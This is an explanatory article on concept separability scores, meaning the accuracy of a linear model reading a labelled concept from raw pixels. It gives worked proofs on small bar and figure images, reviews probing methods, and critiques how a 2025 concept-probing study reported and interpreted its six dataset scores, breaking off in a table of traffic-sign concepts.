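# Concept separability: how well a linear model reads a concept from raw pixels, and what the score can and cannot show

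## What a concept is, what a probe is, and how the separability score is computed

Concept probing is a technique for studying trained neural networks. A researcher picks a property that people have a word for, such as "striped", gathers images with and without it, and trains a small classifier to predict the property from the numbers the network computes for each image. If the classifier gets new images right, those numbers must carry some information about stripes.

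How much a probe's success means depends on how hard the concept is to predict from the image itself. A red traffic sign and a blue one, for example, already differ in their pixel values before any network processes the photographs. A concept separability score is the accuracy with which a linear model, one of the simplest classifiers, predicts the concept from raw pixels. De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) reported such a score for each of six image datasets in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, a study of how the choice of data affects probes. They took a high score to mean that a dataset's concepts lie close to the images, and a low one to mean that the concepts are more abstract.

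### Images, concepts and labels

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the intensity of red, green and blue. Four of the six datasets in the 2025 study were used with networks that take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each of these images is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which a linear model receives as one long list, x. Each position in the list always holds the intensity of the same colour at the same spot in the frame. The list does not record which pixels are neighbours, and an ordinary linear model does not use that information, so a model trained on lists shuffled in the same way for every image would do exactly as well.

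In probing, a concept is a property that a person can name and label in images. The label c is +1 where the concept is present and −1 where it is absent. de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues remark that the dataset defines a concept "extensionally", meaning by its examples, so "yellow belly" means to the classifier whatever the labeller counted as a yellow belly. They relabelled eleven attributes in their bird photographs by whether each was visible in the picture. A bird of a yellow-bellied species with its belly out of view therefore counted as lacking the attribute. They judged 18.2% of the original labels to be wrong. A separability score therefore belongs to a concept together with a particular set of labelled images, and the same concept name can have a different score on other images.

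### The linear model and its test

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. With the threshold moved to the other side as a constant b, the rule is to predict "present" when

$$w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b > 0,$$

where d is the length of the list. To detect a red sign that always fills the middle of the frame, a model could put positive weights on the red values there and negative ones on the green and blue. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes the geometry: the inputs for which the sum is exactly zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface that cuts the space of all possible inputs in two, and the weights point at right angles to it.

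A linear model's weights are fixed, so a bright pixel adds the same amount to the sum whatever the rest of the picture contains. The model therefore cannot express "bright here, but only if dark there". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) proves that a single artificial neuron, which divides its inputs in the same way, can perfectly separate examples from non-examples if and only if their convex hulls do not touch. (The convex hull of a set is the set of all weighted averages of its members.) So if some weighted average of images with the concept equals, pixel for pixel, some weighted average of images without it, every linear model misclassifies at least one of those images.

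A training procedure such as logistic regression adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the labels of a set of training images. A good fit on those images is not evidence that the probe can read the concept, because with 500 images and 150,528 weights, some hyperplane will almost always separate the images perfectly, even if the labels are random. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, raise this problem for layers with very many features and call measurements from such an overfitted classifier "entirely meaningless". The remedy is to count correct predictions only on held-out images, which were not used in training.

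Many hyperplanes can fit the same training data, and held-out testing does not remove the choice among them. *Probing the Probes* notes that when the training data are perfectly separable, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights has no finite best solution, and the weights grow without limit while their direction settles towards the hyperplane with the widest margin between the two groups. A penalty on large weights leads to a different hyperplane. Two researchers using linear models on the same pictures can therefore get somewhat different scores, and either can expect a different score with more training images.

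The test images also need to be balanced, half with the concept and half without. In the original labels of the bird dataset, 289 of 11,788 photographs show a needle-shaped bill, so a classifier that always answered "no needle bill" would be right on more than 97% of them without having learned anything. On a balanced set it would score 0.5, which is the chance level for a concept that is either present or absent.

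The separability score is then the share of n held-out images on which the sign of the sum matches the label:

$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(w \cdot x_i + b) = c_i\big].$$

The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, so a model that is right on 120 of 200 held-out images scores 0.6. De Sousa Ribeiro and his co-authors define the score in a single clause. Their table has one number per dataset, although each dataset came with ten or eleven concepts, so the number is presumably an average. Very different datasets could have the same average. An average of 0.6 over ten concepts could come from ten concepts at 0.6, or from two that a linear model reads perfectly and eight at chance.

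Because guessing already earns 0.5, raw accuracies look better than they are. The usual correction rescales them so that chance becomes 0 and perfection stays at 1:

$$a' = \frac{a - 0.5}{0.5}.$$

For a concept with two values and a chance level of 0.5, an accuracy of 0.6 becomes a score of 0.2, a fifth of the way from chance to perfect accuracy. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, use the general form, (a − chance)/(1 − chance), and set anything below chance to zero. They needed it because some of their concepts had five values and a chance level of 0.2. For those concepts, an accuracy of 0.6 becomes a score of 0.5.

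There is also sampling error to reckon with. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

For a = 0.6, the standard error is 0.049 with n = 100 and 0.015 with n = 1,000. The 2025 study tested its probes on balanced sets of 100, 200 or 1,000 images, depending on the dataset. With 100 images, guessing scores 0.6 or higher about one time in 35. If the tests for eleven concepts were independent, the chance of at least one such score from guessing would be more than one in four. The formula accounts only for the random choice of test images. A different set of training images would also change the result, which is one reason to repeat the whole procedure with fresh samples, as the study did five times for its experiments.

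### Layers, activations and probes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units. A typical unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, then applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing any negative result with zero. The final number is the unit's activation, and a layer's activations together are its representation of the image. The non-linear steps distinguish a network from a linear model. They make it easy to compute a condition such as "bright here, but only if dark there", and a later layer may contain a unit that does so.

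A probe is a classifier trained on activations to predict a concept that the network was not asked to output. The example in the 2025 study is a network that names the species of a bird, with a probe that predicts from its activations whether a yellow belly is visible. Training the probe leaves the network as it was. Alain and Bengio, who proposed linear probes as a general tool, liken them to thermometers placed at many points in the network at once. If h stands for the activations that the image x produces at some layer, a linear probe makes the same test as before,

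$$\operatorname{sign}(w \cdot h + b) = c,$$

with weights of its own, and probe accuracy is the share of held-out images that pass it. The only change from the separability score is that h has taken the place of x. One could call the score the accuracy of a probe on the input itself, before the first layer, and Alain and Bengio's own layer-by-layer measurements begin at that point. Probes need not be linear, however. De Sousa Ribeiro and his co-authors used five kinds, of which two were linear and the others were a decision-tree method and two small neural networks, so a probe accuracy from their study can reflect non-linear work by the probe as well as by the network.

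People mostly use probes to find where a model holds information and where it loses it. Theodoridis and colleagues wanted to know why vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, fail on simple questions about traffic scenes. They generated simulated scenes that differed in only one concept, such as whether a pedestrian is present or which way the pedestrian is walking, and trained linear probes on the activations at every stage of the models. When both the probes and the model failed, they called the failure perceptual. When the probes succeeded but the model still answered wrongly, they called it cognitive, because the activations contained the information but the model had not connected it with the words.

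A failed probe does not rule out that the network encodes the concept nonlinearly. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that they use "not encoded" to mean only "not linearly encoded". A successful probe may have found only a correlation between the activations and the concept that the network never uses, as Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) warn in their survey, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*. Similar cautions apply to a linear model on pixels, except that there is no network, so the question of what it uses does not arise.

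Other papers use "separability" for a different quantity, the geometry of a network's activations. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2022) uses "concept separability" to mean how far apart two groups of inputs lie in a space built from a layer's activations. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) measures "conceptual separation" by dividing the distance between two concepts' activations by the distance within each. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) does use "concept separability" for the success of linear classifiers, but it fits them to the layers of a language model, not to raw input.

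### What "abstract" could mean

The 2025 study describes concepts with high scores as "closer to the images" and those with lower scores, down to 0.52, as "more abstract", in a passing remark about how varied the datasets are. Whether this is true depends on what "abstract" means, and the literature uses the word in several different senses.

The sense of "abstract" closest to what the score measures is computational. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, describes abstract features as more removed from the data. According to the review, abstract concepts can often be built from less abstract ones and stay the same under most local changes to the input, so the representations that capture them are generally highly non-linear functions of the raw pixels. If "abstract" means "needs non-linear computation", then it is almost true by definition that a linear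 model should do badly on abstract concepts. But a concept that is not abstract in this sense can also score low, because a few hundred training images may be too few to find the linear rule that separates it.

A second usage ranks concepts by their place in a hierarchy of categories. *Seeing the Intangible* (Martinez Pandiani and Presutti, 2023) reviews how several fields describe the content of images and finds a shared hierarchy of three tiers: colours, textures and shapes at the bottom; objects, persons and places in the middle; and a top tier with little agreement about what belongs in it. *Looking Beyond the Obvious* (Mago, Mettes and Rudinac, 2025), a survey of work on video, puts mood, genre and artistic style at the top. By this standard "furry" is about as concrete as a concept can be, because it is a texture. Yet fur can be any colour and appear anywhere in the frame, so it is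 hard to think of a fixed set of pixel weights that would pick it out.

A concept can also be called abstract because it is defined by relations between parts. The synthetic train images in the 2025 study include the concept "passenger train", which requires at least two wagons that each contain a circle, so no single part determines whether the concept applies. Martinez Pandiani and Presutti place relations such as "man holding cup" in the top tier, so the relational and hierarchical senses overlap, but neither determines the score. Suppose that every image in a set has a circle and a square in the same two positions, and the concept is "the circle is on the left". A linear model can read this relation from the pixels without error, because only two arrangements occur.

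Cognitive scientists keep the term "abstract concept" for things like freedom or violence, which have no single bounded object one could point to. None of the concepts in the 2025 study is of that kind. Neuroscientists use "abstract" in another sense, which nearly reverses the claim. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) explains that, in neuroscience, a brain area represents a concept in an "abstract" format when the direction that separates, say, one shape from another stays the same across contexts, such as red or blue shapes. Linear classifiers work well on such a representation and carry over from one context to the next. In this sense, a pixel space in which a linear model reads the concept equally well in every context would count as abstract, and a high score would, if anything, be evidence for abstraction.

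## Bars and squares: small images where the score can be worked out by hand

When images have nine pixels, we can list every image in the set and calculate by hand the best accuracy a linear model could reach. Let a black pixel be 0 and a white pixel be 1, and let half of the images have the concept. The best linear accuracy is the largest share of these images that any choice of weights and threshold classifies correctly. The separability score also depends on which model the training procedure finds. Apart from sampling luck, the score cannot exceed the best linear accuracy, and for some very simple image sets it is far lower.

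### A white square

Suppose the images with the concept show a white square in a fixed place, and the images without it are entirely black. A model with weight 1 on one pixel inside the square, weight 0 on every other pixel and a threshold of 1/2 scores 100%. If the square can be anywhere, one pixel is no longer enough, but a model with weight 1 on every pixel and the same threshold also scores 100%. Its sum is the total brightness of the image, which is 0 for a black image and 16 for a 4 × 4 square in any position.

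Neither has anything to do with squareness, since a single white dot would also pass the brightness test. A perfect score means the image set contains some cue that a weighted sum can detect, and here the cue is brightness.

Comparing a 2 × 2 square with a line of four pixels removes that cue, because both have four white pixels. Each shape appears at every position, and a shape that runs off one edge comes back in at the opposite one. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, proved that a linear rule whose answer does not depend on where a black-and-white figure stands can only be a threshold on the number of white pixels. In the proof, if some weights separate the two classes, so does every shifted copy of them, because the image set contains every shift of every image. The average of all the shifted copies then separates the classes too, and its weights are all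 equal. But equal weights give the square and the line the same total, so no linear model can separate them perfectly.

### Horizontal and vertical bars

A 3 × 3 image has room for three horizontal bars, h₁ to h₃, each a white row on black, and three vertical ones, v₁ to v₃. Adding the three horizontal images pixel by pixel gives an all-white image, written **1**, and so does adding the three vertical ones. Suppose a linear model were right on all six, with w·x + b positive for every horizontal bar and zero or negative for every vertical one. Then

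$$\sum_{i}(w\cdot h_i+b) = w\cdot \mathbf{1}+3b > 0,$$
$$\sum_{j}(w\cdot v_j+b) = w\cdot \mathbf{1}+3b \le 0,$$

which is a contradiction, so no linear model gets all six right.

Five out of six is easy. Put weight 1 on the three pixels of the left column, 0 elsewhere, and answer "horizontal" when the sum exceeds 1/2. Every horizontal bar crosses the left column once and gives a sum of 1. The vertical bars in the middle and right columns give 0. Only the vertical bar in the left column, with a sum of 3, ends up on the wrong side. In an n × n image the same rule still makes one mistake in 2n images, so the best linear accuracy is

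$$\frac{2n-1}{2n},$$

or 83% for n = 3, 95% for n = 10 and 99.8% for n = 224. A proof that a linear model cannot separate two classes perfectly therefore says very little about how high its accuracy can go.

Training a logistic regression on these bars does not produce the left-column rule, because training minimizes a total penalty rather than the number of mistakes. The penalty for each image grows steeply with the size of a miss and shrinks only slowly with the size of a success. Under the left-column rule, the five correct bars clear the threshold by 1/2 each and the misread one misses it by 5/2, so the margins cancel. They cancel for any other weights too, because the two sums above are equal. When the margins average zero, no model has a lower total penalty than one that gives every image a sum of zero. The fitted model therefore has all its weights at zero, gives every bar the same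 answer and scores 50%.

This result extends beyond bars. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a concept from a network's activations, proves that if the average input is the same in both classes, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant one, for any convex loss (a penalty whose curve never bends downwards, as in logistic regression). The proof replaces each input with its class average, which cannot raise the expected loss. When the averages are equal, this makes every input identical, so the predictor outputs a constant. The square and the line that could stand anywhere also meet this condition, since every pixel is white equally often in both classes. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some linear scores can still rank the two classes better than chance, but a logistic probe fitted to optimality outputs a constant on the data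 it was fitted to. They add that the averages are equal only on the fitting sample, and this need not carry over to new data.

Held-out testing gives the bars an even lower score. When a linear model is trained on five of the six bars, some rule always fits those five perfectly, but because the two totals must agree, every such rule puts the sixth bar on the wrong side. Holding out each bar in turn therefore gives an accuracy of 0%, even though some linear rule classifies five of the six correctly.

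### Bars with reversed contrast

If we add the negative of every image to the set, swapping black and white but keeping the label, a black row on white also counts as a horizontal bar. Each class is then symmetric about the same uniform grey image. Under this condition, no linear model gets more than 75% right, whatever the concept or image size.

To prove it, write f(x) = w·x + b and let x̄ = **1** − x be the negative of x. Then

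$$f(x)+f(\bar x) = w\cdot\mathbf{1}+2b,$$

which is the same number s for every image. If s is zero or negative, f cannot be positive for both an image and its negative, so the model answers "present" for at most one image in each pair and misses at least half of the images that have the concept. If s is positive, f is positive for at least one image in each pair, and the model is wrong on at least half of the images without the concept. Either way it is wrong on at least a quarter of the whole set.

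A linear model reaches this limit on the bars if it gives pixels in the top and middle rows weight 1 and those in the bottom row weight −2, and calls a bar horizontal when the sum exceeds 1. Every vertical bar, white or black, sums to 0, so the model gets all six right. The white horizontal bars sum to 3, 3 and −6 and the black ones to −3, −3 and 6, so the model gets three of those six right, and nine of the twelve bars overall. Larger images do not raise this accuracy, whereas for white bars alone the best linear accuracy climbs towards 100% as the images grow.

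The pixels always determine which way a bar runs. In a vertical-bar image, whether the bar is white or black, every pixel has the same value as the one beneath it. In a horizontal-bar image, at least one pixel differs from the one beneath it. A rule that sums the squared differences between vertical neighbours and labels the bar horizontal when the total is above zero is therefore 100% accurate. A linear model cannot compute this sum because each term includes a product of two pixels.

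### Why the best linear accuracy is almost never one half

For balanced classes there is a general formula. A model that answers "present" when w·x > t is right on the share of concept images above the threshold and on the share of the others at or below it, and each class counts for half. Reversing the weights turns a rule that does worse than chance into one that does better. The best linear accuracy is therefore

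$$a^* = \frac12+\frac12\max_{w,t}\Big|P(w\cdot x>t\mid \text{concept})-P(w\cdot x>t\mid \text{no concept})\Big|.$$

For the white 3 × 3 bars, the largest gap is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, which gives a score of 5/6. With the negatives added, the largest gap is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2, which gives a score of 3/4.

The formula gives exactly 1/2 only if every half-space contains equal shares of the two classes. By the Cramér–Wold theorem of 1936, this happens only when the two classes have the same distribution of images. Lyons and Zumbrun (2016), in *A Calculus Proof of the Cramér-Wold Theorem*, prove the theorem in the form used here, that two probability distributions are identical if they agree on every half-space. They show that the half-space probabilities determine the average distance from any point to a random draw from the distribution, and then recover the distribution from those distances by repeated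 differentiation.

Digital images allow a simpler argument because there are finitely many of them. Consider the set of images whose probability differs between the two classes. Some hyperplane separates an image at a corner of the set's convex hull from the rest of the set. Any other images on its side of the hyperplane are equally probable in both classes and cancel out, so the gap equals the difference in probability for that one image, which is not zero.

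If a concept is visible at all, no image can belong to both classes, so the two classes have different distributions and some linear model does better than chance. Cholaquidis and Hernández-Banadik (2026), in *Weak Convergence from Projections Along a Positive-Measure Set of Directions*, prove a result which implies that, for bounded data such as pixel values, two different distributions have different projections along almost every direction. A linear model with random weights would therefore do at least slightly better than chance, given the right threshold.

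The trace can be tiny, even when the pixels fully determine the concept. Let the concept be "an odd number of white pixels", and let every black-and-white image of a given size be equally likely. Counting the white pixels always gives the right answer. For 3 × 3 images, the best a linear model can do is answer "odd" when five or more pixels are white, which is right on 326 of the 512 images, or 63.7%. For 224 × 224 images, the best linear accuracy is about 50.2%. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of a measured accuracy is 0.016, nearly nine times the model's advantage over random guessing. It would take about 79,000 test images to make the standard error as small as that advantage.

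Finding the best weights is also hard. In *Integral Probability Metrics Meet Neural Networks*, Paik, Celentano and colleagues (2023) build a statistical test on the largest gap over all half-spaces. They note that the search for this gap is non-convex, so it can get stuck at a rule that only beats its near neighbours, and they use logistic regression as a stand-in. But for one of their examples, two normal distributions with the same mean and variances of 1 and 1.4 along one axis, the best linear accuracy is about 52%, and by the theorem in *LEACE* a logistic regression fitted to the full distributions would return a constant.

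A separability score at chance therefore means that the training procedure failed to find the linear advantage with that number of images, not that the concept is missing from them. That advantage may be large, as with the bars, or tiny, as with the odd counts.

### Connected figures and the limits of local evidence

The best-known results on the limits of weighted sums come from Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969). Their perceptron is more powerful than a linear model on pixels. It first applies a set of detectors to the image, each of which can compute any function of its own few pixels, then compares a weighted sum of their outputs with a threshold. They describe this as "adding up evidence obtained from many small experiments". A linear model on black-and-white pixels is the special case in which each detector uses one pixel.

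They asked whether such a device can tell if a figure is connected (all in one piece) when no detector sees more than a small patch. Four figures are enough to show that it cannot. Each has three long parallel lines, with a short stroke at each end that joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom one. If the two strokes go to different lines, the figure is a single S-shaped curve or its mirror image. If both go to the same line, the figure is a closed loop with a separate line beside it.

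With both strokes at the top, the figure is disconnected, so its total must not exceed the threshold. Moving either stroke down alone connects the figure, so either move must raise the total past the threshold. No detector covers both ends, so moving both strokes down changes the total by the sum of the two increases. The perceptron therefore classifies the result as connected, although it is again a disconnected loop and line. As with the bars, the totals of the two connected figures add up to the same number as those of the two disconnected figures, so no threshold can separate the two pairs.

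Detectors can also be limited by how many pixels they use, instead of how far apart those pixels are. Wang (2000) defines the order of a property as the smallest k for which a perceptron can compute it with detectors that each sense at most k pixels. Convexity has an order of at most three, because a figure is not convex if the midpoint between two of its points lies outside it, and a detector can check one such triple. Connectedness has no fixed order. Minsky and Papert showed this in 1967 with an image whose odd-numbered rows are all white, so the figure is connected only if each row in between has at least one white pixel. With m in-between rows of 4m² pixels each, the order is m. Wang notes that the order of connectedness grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of pixels. For a 100 × 100 image whose opposite edges join, Minsky and Papert put it at many hundreds of pixels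 per detector, so the evidence is hardly local.

These theorems are about classifying every figure correctly, while a separability score is an average over figures. A linear model on the pixels can still classify three of the four figures above correctly.

The choice of images matters here as well. In *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*, Doroudi recalls a less famous result from the same book, which surprised its authors at first. Perceptrons can detect connectedness if the images are guaranteed to contain no holes. This follows from a formula that goes back to Euler. The number of white pixels, minus the number of adjacent white pairs, plus the number of all-white 2 × 2 blocks, equals the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. The total is a sum of local counts, each involving at most four pixels. Without holes it equals the number of pieces, so a threshold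 between 1 and 2 separates connected images from disconnected ones. Among the four figures, the loop with its separate line has two pieces and one hole, so its total is 1, the same as for the S-shaped curve.

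## The 2025 concept-probing study that scored six datasets

Nobody can list every possible photograph, so a separability score for real images has to come from an experiment. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues reported their six scores as background to a study of how a probe's training data affect its accuracy. They presented the study at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025 and also released an extended version with two appendices.

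The main burden of probing is labelling images, because every concept needs its own labelled set. De Sousa Ribeiro and his co-authors complain that researchers have relied on intuition about how many images they need. They cite a 2024 study of game-playing programs in which Pálsson and Björnsson used vast amounts of data because the required number was unclear. They therefore measured how many training images a probe needs, whether larger networks are harder to probe, whether a probe can reuse images from the network's own training set, and how much harm wrong labels do.

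### Networks, concepts and probes

They probed eight trained networks on six datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Network (its own test accuracy) | Concepts, with examples | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | objects of 1,000 classes | ViT (84.2%) | 11: furry, red, round | 100 |
| DeepFashion | clothes of 12 categories | ResNet101 (59.6%) | 11: hooded, strapless | 200 |
| Places365 | scenes of 365 categories | ResNet50 (54.7%) | 10: airplane, dog, ship | 1,000 |
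| CUB | birds of 200 species | ResNet50 (85.8%) | 11: needle-shaped bill, blue belly | 100 |
| GTSRB | 43 types of German traffic sign | MobileNetV2 (about 98%) | 10: red ground, triangular | 200 |
| XTRAINS | computer-drawn trains | three VGGNets (about 99% each) | 11: passenger train, long wagon | 1,000 |

The networks range in size from about 420,000 adjustable weights, in two of the train networks, to 85.8 million in the ViT. Each train network recognises one type of train, while the other networks sort images into many classes.

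ImageNet already had a companion set of concept labels for colours, shapes and textures, and the train images came with their own. For the traffic signs, the researchers wrote a formal description based on the 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals, then labelled images by hand. Places365 has labels only for the type of scene, so they probed for the ten object categories of CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs.

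The study trained five kinds of probe on the networks' activations. Two are linear: logistic regression and a ridge classifier, which penalises large weights and was tested at nine penalty strengths between 0.01 and 100. The third, LightGBM, combines many decision trees, and the fourth is a small neural network with one hidden layer of ten units. These four read one layer at a time. The fifth, the mapping network, has the same shape as the small network but first searches the layers of the probed network for a useful subset of units.

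Each probe had a balanced set of 500 training images, except in the experiment on training-set size. For some ImageNet and CUB concepts, the set had the nearest available number instead. A quarter of the training data was used for validation, for example to decide when to stop training. All results are averages over five runs with different samples.

### How many images the probes needed

The study measured how the accuracy of every kind of probe changed with training-set size. For concepts relevant to the network's task, accuracy rose quickly and began to level off at about 200 images. Probes for irrelevant concepts needed more images and were still less accurate. With 250 images, about 0.8% of the network's own training data, the probes reached on average 97.3% of their highest measured accuracy.

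The 97.3% is a ratio of raw accuracies, which makes the small training sets look slightly better than they are because guessing alone earns an accuracy of 0.5. If the highest accuracy is 0.9, guessing reaches 56% of it, and 97.3% of it is 0.876. Rescaling so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1 turns 0.876 and 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.8, and the ratio falls to 94%.

A similar flattening appears in a language-model study, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains probes to predict whether a written answer meets a grading criterion. Their macro-F1, which weights both classes equally, was 0.805 with 100 training questions, 0.828 with 500 and 0.834 with 1,000. These counts are not directly comparable with those in the image study, because the language-model study's main training set has more than seven labelled criteria per answer.

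De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues believe they are the first to examine how such properties of the data affect concept probes. An earlier paper, *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), addresses the narrower question of sample size. It recommends training-set sizes based on how much data it takes to tell two probing results apart statistically. This is a stricter test than checking whether a curve levels off, because two probes can each be near their plateau while the difference between them is still too small to detect. The recommended size sometimes changed with the test set, which the paper attributes to classifiers that had not been trained as well as they could be.

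A plateau also doesn't show what the probe has learned. *Probing the Probes* disputes the common assumption that a probe with high accuracy has captured the intended concept. If the probe relied on a cue that appears with the concept in every image, more training images would not reveal this.

The probes with a penalty on large weights did better on average. The mapping network was significantly more accurate than all the other probes on all eight networks except the one for Places365. The ridge classifier gained least when the training set grew from 500 to 1,000 images.

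Probe accuracy rose slightly with the size of the network. The authors rescaled the traffic-sign and train networks and kept only versions whose test accuracy stayed within 1.5% of the original's. Probe accuracy was 1.8% higher on average in the largest versions, although they had predicted no change or a slight fall. Shrinking the networks lowered probe accuracy, and the drop was 3.9% for the train networks, perhaps because a small network has to compress its representations.

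Reusing the network's own training images made no measurable difference on the same two datasets. The line of best fit sloped down by only 0.0041, which was not significantly different from zero in a t-test. The last experiment flipped some of the training labels, and a moderate amount of this noise did little harm to the probes.

All of these results concern probes on activations. The authors expected probes to need few images because a trained network has already extracted much of the information relevant to its task. A linear model on raw pixels lacks this advantage, so the probes' plateau at 200 images is not evidence that a separability score has levelled off at 200 images, or at 500.

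### The scores and the sentence that interprets them

The separability scores stand in a table that describes the datasets, together with two measures of how complex the images are.

| Dataset | Concept separability | Image entropy | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.84 | 0.79 | 2.44 |
| Places365 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| CUB | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
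| DeepFashion | 0.58 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| XTRAINS | 0.52 | 0.76 | 2.00 |

The authors cite a 2013 paper by Yu and Winkler for the complexity measures and give no formulas. Entropy usually measures how evenly the pixels spread over the possible brightness values, so a plain image has low entropy. The compression ratio is usually an image's size before compression divided by its size afterwards, so a plain image has a high ratio.

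The datasets rank differently in each of the three columns. Places365 has the highest entropy and GTSRB the highest compression ratio. On the usual definitions, DeepFashion's images are the simplest by entropy but the most complex by compression. GTSRB and XTRAINS are close on both complexity measures, yet they have the highest and the lowest separability scores.

This is possible because entropy and compression ratio depend only on the images, while the separability score also depends on the labels. If someone relabelled the train images by whether each is brighter than a fixed level, the entropy and compression ratio would not change, but a linear model could read the new concept almost perfectly, since average brightness is a weighted sum of the pixels.

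The paper interprets the scores in a single sentence, which also defines the score as "the accuracy of a linear model predicting the concepts from the images". It describes the concepts in some settings as "closer to the images, indicated by a high concept separability score", and in others as "more abstract". The paragraph also discusses the complexity of the images and the networks, to support the claim that the six datasets represent a variety of settings in which someone might use probes.

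The study only needed to show that its datasets differ. A rough score is enough for that, and values from 0.52 to 0.84 do show a difference. The study does not mention the score again when reporting its results. It does not compare the score with the accuracy of the probes, or test whether concepts with low scores need more training images or suffer more from wrong labels. It interprets low scores as a sign that concepts are abstract, but none of its experiments tests this interpretation.

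*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used the same kind of measurement as a control in studying a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. The researchers trained sparse linear models, which use only a few of the available activations, to predict human chess concepts from each layer at successive stages of training. They also fitted the same kind of model to the network's raw input to see how much of a concept was readable before the network processed it. A second control used random concepts to check that the probes were finding specific concepts and could not simply separate arbitrary sets of positions.

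### What the published description leaves out

The extended version doesn't report the linear model, image size, number of training images, method of averaging over concepts, or variation in the results, which one would need to reproduce the six scores. Its two appendices deal only with the new labels for the birds and the traffic signs.

The study presumably treated the pixels like any other set of activations, fitting logistic regression or the ridge classifier to 500 images at the network's input size. That size is 224 × 224 pixels for the four photograph datasets other than GTSRB, 128 × 128 for GTSRB and 152 × 152 for XTRAINS. The study may instead have shrunk the images first, which is common before fitting a linear model and can change the score a great deal.

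A simplified case shows how much. Suppose that an image with the concept is a fixed pattern μ plus random noise, and an image without it is −μ plus noise. The noise is independent in each of the d pixel values and has variance 1. If Δ is the length of μ, the best linear model is right with probability Φ(Δ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A simple way to learn the weights from n training images is to multiply each image by its label, +1 or −1, and average the results. The accuracy on new images is then approximately

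$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{\Delta^2+d/n}}\right).$$

The term d/n is the error added by learning the weights from a limited sample. Each of the d weights has a random error with variance 1/n.

When Δ = 2, the best linear model is right 97.7% of the time. A linear model trained on 500 colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, where d/n is about 301, is right only 59% of the time. With 10,000 training images, its accuracy rises to 82%. Shrinking the images to 32 × 32 by averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels raises the accuracy to 90% with only 500 training images, provided the pattern is smooth enough to be constant within each block. These figures do not carry over to the six datasets, because neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated. Still, two researchers who followed the study's one-clause definition could report 0.59 and 0.90 for the same images and concept if one of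 them shrank the images first.

The shortage of training images is a particular problem for CUB, the bird dataset. After the relabelling, only 141 photographs had a visible blue belly, so a balanced set for that concept can contain at most 282 images. If 100 of them are for testing, at most 182 remain for training. The CUB average may therefore combine concepts with 500 training images and concepts with fewer than 200.

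For Places365, it is unclear which images the model received. The ten concepts come from CIFAR-10, and the paper states that the probes' training data do not overlap with the network's, but it does not state whether the labelled pictures were CIFAR-10 photographs. Those are 32 × 32 pixels, so enlarging them to 224 × 224 would give the linear model 150,528 inputs with no more information than the original 3,072.

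The paper describes all its experimental results as averages over five repetitions, but it is unclear whether this includes the scores. It gives no range or standard deviation for the scores, and no values for individual concepts. If the linear model had the same test sets as the probes, a single run on ImageNet would involve 1,100 predictions, 100 for each of 11 concepts, and the standard error of the average would be about 0.015. Five fully independent runs would reduce it to about 0.007. In either case, the difference between ImageNet at 0.59 and DeepFashion at 0.58 is too small to establish which has the higher score, while the gap between GTSRB and all the others is far too large to come from the choice of test images.

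## Traffic signs: a score of 0.84

The highest score in the 2025 study, 0.84, is for GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. Traffic signs have plain colours and simple outlines, which fits the idea that their concepts lie close to the images. But the images are also cropped around the sign, sorted into a few dozen types and taken from a limited number of physical signs. Each of these could raise a linear model's accuracy without making the concepts less abstract.

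### The benchmark

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues introduced the dataset for a competition in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (2011) and reported the final results in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). They took the images from about ten hours of video, filmed from a car on German roads during the day in 2010. The camera caught each sign many times as the car approached, and they call the images of one physical sign a track.

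A slow pass produced up to 250 images, many of them nearly identical. To limit the share of the data that came from such passes, the team kept 30 evenly spaced images from each track and dropped tracks with fewer than 30. They also dropped types of sign with fewer than nine tracks. This left 51,840 images of 43 types, with 30 images for each of 1,728 physical signs. A quarter of the images form the official test set, and no sign has images in both the training and test sets.

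Each image contains one sign with a margin of 10%, or at least five pixels, around it. According to the dataset page of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, a sign can be off-centre if it was near the edge of the camera frame. The annotations give the coordinates of a box around every sign.

### The ten concepts

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues took 200 random images of each type from the training set and 60 of each from the test set. They labelled these images by hand for 41 concepts and probed ten of them.

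| Concept | Training images with it (of 8,600) | Test images with it (of 2,580) |
|---|---|---|
| any symbol | 7,612 | 2,290 |
| white ground (count includes yellow) | 6,451 | 1,941 |
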